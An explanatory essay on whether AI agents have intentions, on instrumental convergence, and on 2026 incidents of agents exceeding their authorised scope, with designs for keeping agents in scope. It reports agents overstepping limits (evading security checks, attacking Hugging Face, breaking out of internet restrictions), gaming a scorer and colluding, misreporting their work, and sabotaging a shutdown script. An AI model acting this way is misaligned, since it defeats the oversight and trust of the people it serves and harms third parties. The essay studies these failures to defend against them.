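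Two 2026 papers tested how common planning is in language models. *What's the plan?* (2026) looked for models that first represent a word they will write later, then choose earlier words that lead to it. It reports evidence of this across 23 open models, some with as few as a billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that larger models in the Qwen-3 family planned better. For example, a model that was going to write "accountant" represented that word in advance, which caused it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

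Such findings call for caution, because a model can contain information about a later word without using it to choose that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they changed that activity, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other models relied on the rhyme word in the first line throughout. Studies that measure planning at different places in a network may therefore reach different results about which models plan.

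Internal evidence is hard for an agent to fake and can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But researchers need access to the network and some idea of what to look for. Squares and rhymes are easy to specify, but nobody has an equally clear list of what to look for in an agent that might be planning to remove patients. Even a complete map of the Sokoban player's route would not show why it wants the boxes on the targets. The director's best approach is to use the agent's reasoning or internal activity to form a hypothesis about its aim, then change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

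### Do these systems have intentions at all?

Some researchers think we shouldn't use the word "intention" for machines. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing language models with words such as "believes" and "intends". A language model learns from text written by people who have intentions, so it can write "I intend to help" whether or not anything in it corresponds to an intention.

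A second objection is that we often can't tell which intention to ascribe. If a dog looks at unattended food and then at its owner, we can guess its beliefs from its behaviour because we know what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that with language models we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, as with the two explanations of GPT-4's refusal to translate. A model's goals can also change with a few words in its instructions, which makes it unclear whether an intention belongs to the model or to a role it is playing.

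The first argument for attributing goals to an agent is that they help us predict what it will do. We can predict what the CoinRun agent will do at a passable wall if we describe it as trying to move right, but not if we describe it as trying to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues quantified this idea in a small grid world by comparing how probable an agent's path was if it was pursuing some goal with how probable it was if it was following a fixed rule. An agent that headed for the wrong place had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The consistent rankings of Brown and Young's agents also support describing them as having goals.

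If predicting a system's behavior by attributing intentions to it were enough to show that it has them, a thermostat would have intentions, so the stronger argument is about how the system works. In Bratman's planning theory, intentions settle questions about what to do, prompt a search for means and rule out other options. If an artificial agent has states that play these three roles, anyone who refuses to call them intentions needs a further reason. One possible reason is that intentions require consciousness. Someone who holds that view can still accept every prediction about what the agent will do, and will disagree only about what to call the state behind it.

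By this standard, current systems have intentions to varying degrees. The Sokoban network forms plans that control its movements, but only within one puzzle. A model that has chosen a rhyme has decided very little, and only briefly. An agent whose decisions play all three roles throughout a long task comes much closer to having full intentions, but the decisions of the agents that abandoned their written plans did not play those roles throughout.

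The clinic's director can therefore say that her agent intended to remove the patients, meaning that it removed them because this would lower the missed rate. To say that it was committed to removing them, she would need to know more, such as whether it would have looked for another way if the booking system had rejected the command.

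## Designing general-purpose agents whose intentions match their stated goals

If the booking system had rejected the command to remove the high-risk patients, a program that could do nothing else would have stopped, but a general-purpose agent could have looked for another way to lower the missed rate. It might have marked those patients as having moved house, put them on a list excluded from the missed rate, or written to them suggesting that they register elsewhere. The director might not have thought to forbid any of these.

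### Why generality widens the gap

A program that only sends texts can mishandle the instruction "deal with missed appointments" in a few ways, such as texting the wrong patients. A general-purpose agent knows about fines, overbooking, bus timetables and staff rotas, so it can interpret the instruction as being about any of them, and it has several ways to act on each interpretation. If there are six interpretations and ten ways to act on each, there are 60 combinations, and the director would have to foresee every bad one to prohibit each explicitly.

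Generality also removes the safeguard that task networks offered. In a task network, the director could prevent refusal by leaving it out of the planner's methods. A general-purpose agent devises its own methods, so it can still do anything she leaves out.

Such agents also work for longer without supervision, which gives them more attempts at overcoming obstacles. Suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a one in 200 chance of succeeding, independently of the others. An agent that gives up after five attempts will succeed about 2.5 per cent of the time, while one that makes 500 attempts will succeed about 92 per cent of the time. A restriction that stopped earlier agents may therefore fail to stop a more persistent one, even if the new agent is no cleverer.

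### Whether different goals lead to the same subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources, whatever their designers had asked for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Its conclusion, that agents with different final goals would tend to converge on the same instrumental goals, is usually called instrumental convergence. The argument depends on four premises.

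1. The agent cares about some result and chooses actions by how much they help to bring it about.
2. For most results, it helps to stay in operation, keep the same goal, and have more resources and ability.
3. The agent can recognise this and do something about it.
4. Nothing else the agent cares about, and no cost or risk, outweighs the help.

An agent that satisfies all four will pursue these instrumental goals. To conclude that it would be dangerous, we also have to assume that people want the same resources or want to be able to switch the agent off. Bostrom adds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent agent to see that its goal is bad.

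In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the claim about most results. He supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires, treats them as randomly drawn, and works out which choices a rational agent would tend to make. Such an agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that give it more options later. Gallow finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

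We can calculate the preference for more choices in a simple case. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another lets the agent pick any of three. If its desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will choose the second door three times out of four. Being switched off resembles the first door, because a switched-off agent makes no more choices. But the odds depend on how many outcomes we count behind each door, and a three-in-four preference is much weaker than a determination to stay switched on whatever the consequences.

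Defenders of the argument can answer that developers train agents to finish tasks rather than giving them random goals, and most tasks are easier with more time, information and access. This makes shared subgoals more likely for the agents that companies build than for Gallow's random ones, but it also makes the subgoals more modest. An agent that has to send 1,000 reminders needs the clinic's phone numbers and an account with a supplier, but wouldn't benefit from a data centre once it has them.

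An agent that wanted to be as certain as possible of success would always benefit a little from more resources. Bostrom argued that even an agent with a limited target, such as making a fixed number of paper clips, might go on using resources to check that it had counted them correctly. People seldom treat tasks this way. Someone who has to post a letter doesn't send copies by three couriers to raise the chance of delivery from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Whether trained agents will treat tasks as people do or try to maximise the probability of success depends on what they learn in training, which we can't infer from the four premises.

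### Goals that grow with the task

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) considers how an agent trained on small tasks could come to have large goals. He distinguishes the objective that designers select an agent for from the agent's own goals. In his view, an agent needs six abilities to pursue its own goals, all matters of degree. It has to understand that it is part of the world it acts on (self-awareness), consider many courses of action (planning), judge them by their results (consequentialism), take account of distant and long-term effects (scale), work as a whole towards one plan (coherence) and adapt that plan as things change (flexibility). Ngo argues that these abilities develop only if training favours them, so a system trained to answer questions might become very capable without developing them much.

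Ngo doesn't expect training tasks to be as large as the jobs people will eventually want done. But he thinks that agents frame their goals in terms of concepts, and that when those concepts extend to new situations, the goals can too. An agent trained in a simulation may carry its attitudes toward simulated things over to the real things they resemble. If training always rewards an agent for gathering resources, it may learn the goal of gathering as many as possible, which has no upper limit. Ngo cites humans as a precedent, since some people try to influence the world centuries from now even though evolution never selected anyone for caring about that. Developers will also encourage long-term goals on purpose, because an agent that runs a company has to weigh effects years away.

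Suppose developers train an office agent on single afternoons of work and reward it for leaving no messages unanswered. In one afternoon, the practical way to do this is to answer them. If the agent then works at a clinic for a year, it could also do this by making it harder for people to send the clinic messages. The goal hasn't changed, but the longer period allows a strategy that training never tested. The CoinRun agent went wrong in a similar way when researchers moved the coin.

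Ngo also takes seriously the possibility that advanced agents will have small-scale goals, or goals about following rules, which would give them little reason to seek power. His account relies on possible routes and a human analogy, so it doesn't show how often goals will grow. It would gain support if agents trained on short tasks began to sacrifice success on those tasks for larger results that nobody had rewarded. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents mostly pursued small goals, such as a passing score, though they took very large-scale actions to reach them.

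### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions it may take and systems it may use for a task, as decided by the people in charge. It is usually narrower than what the agent can do. An agent that finds a working password doesn't have permission to use it just because it works, in the same way that a receptionist whose key happens to open the drug cupboard may not take the drugs.

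OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a July post, describes two cases involving a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's instructions, entrants were to submit results on a public website. The model found a real improvement, followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that cut it off from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point.

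The model did the research its users wanted but was wrong about whose instructions governed the reporting. It then treated a security restriction as one more obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

In the other case, the model was supposed to solve a problem. It noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its actions to evade the check. It explained this openly to the user and in its reasoning, so the evasion was clearly deliberate. It is less clear whether the model took "solve this" to mean "obtain a solution", or understood the request and chose a forbidden method.

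The largest case happened in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account of what the agents were trying to do is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research.

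Each agent was told to break into its target through one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would count as failure. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises can't be done that way. An agent that intended to do the exercise would have reported the problem. Many agents instead tried to get the scoring program to record a pass. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages and worked together on this. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

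In Rao and Georgeff's terms, an agent with a single-minded commitment to the exercise would have stopped once it believed the exercise was impossible. Many of these agents believed that but carried on, so their commitment was to the score. They therefore first departed from the stated goal when they decided what would count as success. Another departure came when agents joined the attack. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

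The agents also took assignments from one another, and some went ahead with a proposal because no other agent had vetoed it. They often obeyed limits that other agents had no authority to set, while breaking the limits that came with their task. One researcher suggested that training in collaboration might explain this, but the investigation didn't cover training.

The attack supports part of the argument about shared subgoals, because agents with different exercises all looked for information, access and allies. It doesn't support the idea that agents will always protect themselves. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances or end their runs, because the results might help the others. Another abandoned a risky experiment after estimating that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

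These conclusions about the agents' aims rest on a hurried investigation. The three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. Nearly all the other agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

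### Later models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

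Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's tests covered other situations and completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, for example, success rates of 73 and 16 per cent would produce these figures. The institute also warned that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation.

The reasoning behind these attacks is more informative than their number. In some tests, the instructions limited the agent to a list of targets. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs, the agent understood its limits but did not use them to rule out actions.

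OpenAI then shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. The public reports don't describe the individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misjudged its scope or ignored it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles.

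On 20 September, another research model found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The article doesn't describe the model's task, so we know only that the model broke a limit on how it could pursue that task.

Results from more recent releases are mixed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay in scope and to be honest about what blocked it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting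 their work. These are OpenAI's own results, but if they are right, a model can get better at one part of this problem while getting worse at another.

### Bounded tasks or standing goals

A designer can give an agent a bounded task, such as sending the reminders for June, or a standing goal, such as keeping missed appointments low. An agent with a bounded task stops and loses its permissions when it reaches the task's finishing condition, deadline or spending limit. An agent with a standing goal always has some use for its access and for staying in operation, which strengthens the argument that agents with different goals will share these subgoals.

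The ExploitGym agents each had a bounded task, with one result to obtain and a limited budget, but this didn't limit the means they used. The budgets did help, because activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after many of the runs ended. But METR found that one agent had handed its research to another, which had the same task and a much larger budget left. A budget is therefore a weak limit if another agent can continue the work.

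Bounded tasks make an agent somewhat less useful because somebody has to set each new one, and nobody may be watching between tasks. If the text supplier fails on 1 July, an agent whose job ended in June won't notice. A director who renews the task every month without looking at the results has given the agent a standing goal.

### Approving the plan before the agent acts

Many systems ask a person to approve each sensitive action. OpenAI found that this isn't enough for long tasks, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something that nobody would approve. At the clinic, exporting a list of high-risk patients, writing to patients about other clinics and closing unused records are all routine. Together, these steps could remove the high-risk patients. If the agent has to submit its whole plan before acting, the director can see where the steps lead.

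She also needs the agent to follow the plan, which the agents tested by Oota and colleagues often failed to do. Enforcing the plan improved results in that study, so enforcement needn't make an agent less effective. But a check that only confirms the planned steps happen in order will miss a harmful step between them, so the software has to block actions outside the plan.

Approving plans takes up the director's time. If the agent needs a new plan every two hours and she takes 15 minutes to read each one, an agent that works around the clock will take up three hours of her day. She also can't approve steps the agent hasn't chosen yet, and sensible plans start out incomplete. A reasonable compromise is for her to approve an outline and require further approval before the agent uses a new system or does anything irreversible.

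This arrangement fails if the director approves plans without reading them, or if a plan leaves out the part she would have objected to. OpenAI's finding about omitted obstacles concerned reports of finished work, but a person reviewing plans also depends on the agent's honesty.

### Limits on means

A designer can also state what the agent may not do, separately from what it should achieve. If the designer only penalizes an action, the agent can trade the penalty against a gain. For example, if the clinic's agent earns one point for each missed appointment it prevents and loses five for each patient it removes, it will remove a patient who would otherwise miss six appointments. If the designer prohibits removal instead, the agent will not remove a patient, no matter how many missed appointments that would prevent. In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, this prohibition would be a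 compatibility filter with no override.

Written limits alone have often failed. The ExploitGym agents knew they were allowed only one approach and discussed the restriction at length. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their results, so they worked on making a forbidden method look like the permitted one. According to METR, OpenAI had never built that check. If an agent obeys a limit only to avoid a lower score, it has a reason to hide violations.

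OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. But forgetting can't explain cases where an agent recognised a limit and broke it. After GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to reward the correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This might teach a model to stay within its limits, or to do so only when it expects somebody to check.

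Limits that software enforces don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. But an agent without internet access can't look anything up or deal with a supplier. Enforced limits also fail when they contain gaps, as the 20 September incident showed, and a persistent agent will find more of them. These limits work best when they take away abilities the task doesn't require. The clinic's agent, for example, doesn't need the power to remove patients in order to send them reminders.

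### Pausing to ask

An agent can ask about an unclear goal before it starts, but it also needs to ask when it reaches the limit of its scope partway through a task. Either the agent notices the limit and stops, or a separate monitor stops it. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to check back shows the weakness of relying on the agent to stop itself.

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, pauses it if the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity.

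This is the best direct evidence for any of these designs, but the test was small, OpenAI ran it on its own system, and the replays came from the kind of incident that had prompted the safeguards. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion in the weeks after it restored internal access to the model. During those weeks, however, other OpenAI agents were attacking Hugging Face from inside an evaluation, so safeguards on internal use did not cover every place where agents were running.

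The main drawback is interruption. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 of 10,000 sessions, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real, and users will soon learn to click "continue". OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

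An alarm also has to lead to action. In the 20 September incident, Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An automatic pause would have avoided the delay, but automatic pauses would also stop some harmless runs.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

Every other safeguard can fail, so people need to be able to correct an agent or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows when an agent has its own reason to allow this. Suppose an action's value to a person is *u*, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or let the person decide. A person who knows *u* will allow the action only if *u* is positive, so letting her decide is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], where E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs about *u*. This is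 never less than max(E[*u*], 0), the best the agent can do by itself.

Suppose the clinic's agent could merge patient records that look like duplicates. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that merging them will save 40 staff hours, and a 40 per cent chance that it will mix up different patients and lose 50. Merging would save 4 hours on average (24 − 20). If the director knows which records are duplicates, letting her decide would save 24 hours on average, because she would stop a bad merger. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, letting her decide would still save 19.6.

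The agent has no incentive to defer to the director when it is certain of the outcome. If it is certain that merging will save 40 hours, it expects that leaving the decision to a director who errs 10 per cent of the time will save only 36 hours on average. The agent would then prefer to decide without her, even though its certainty might be mistaken. An agent that reasons this way accepts correction least readily when it is confident and wrong.

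Another approach gives an agent that is switched off as much value as it expected from continuing, so that it has no reason to resist. But *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) points out that such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any other agent it creates. Anthropic's constitution instead asks Claude to give priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even when it disagrees, while leaving it free to object openly. This priority is meant to hold however confident Claude is in its own judgment, but it depends on training having worked.

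Experiments show that the wording of instructions matters. In 2025, Palisade Research had models solve arithmetic problems, warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that the model had been putting the task first rather than trying to survive. However, a later Palisade paper found that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

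An agent that stops whenever someone tells it to may leave work half done. If the director switches hers off while it is moving patient records, some may be in neither system. The designer can require the agent to work in small steps that it can undo, though this slows it somewhat. Shutdown also has to reach every copy of an agent and any work it has handed to others. It can't reverse what has already happened, such as the publication of a research result that other people have copied.

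These designs compensate for one another's weaknesses, so a designer has to decide which to rely on most. The 2026 cases favour enforced limits on access, because agents broke written limits that they understood. Bounded tasks give an agent less time to find a gap in the enforced limits, and a monitor can catch some of the actions that get past them. Plan approval is most useful for irreversible actions.

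### A checklist, tried on the clinic agent

The director can use these questions to judge an agent before giving it a job. The second column describes the agent she told to lower the missed rate, which had full access to the booking system.

| Question | The clinic's agent | What the director could change |
|---|---|---|
| Could it meet the stated goal in a way she would reject? | Yes. Removing patients lowers the missed rate. | Ask for more kept appointments without fewer high-risk patients being seen. |
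| When do the task and its permissions end? | She set no end. | End both after three months unless she renews them. |
| What can it reach that the task doesn't need? | The command that removes patients. | Let it read names, phone numbers and appointment times, and send texts. |
| How does it treat an action that nobody mentioned? | It went ahead with the removals. | Make unlisted actions out of scope, and block them in the software. |
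| Who can widen its scope? | She never told it. | Name herself and the manager, and exclude other agents. |
| How quickly can she stop it, and what would be left half done? | She doesn't know. | Stop it during a trial and see. |
| Do its reports match the system's logs? | She hasn't compared them. | Check a sample every week. |
| What does it do when the task is impossible? | She doesn't know. | Try it on a copy of the system where no permitted method works. |

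The last trial deserves the most attention, because impossible tasks played a large part in starting the trouble in ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test of whether the model declines to exploit a planted weakness during difficult ExploitGym problems. The director could leave the removal command working on her copy, tell the agent not to use it, and make every text fail to send. If the agent reports that it can't lower the missed rate, she can repeat the trial with other temptations. If the rate falls, she should find out how before she lets the agent work with real patients.
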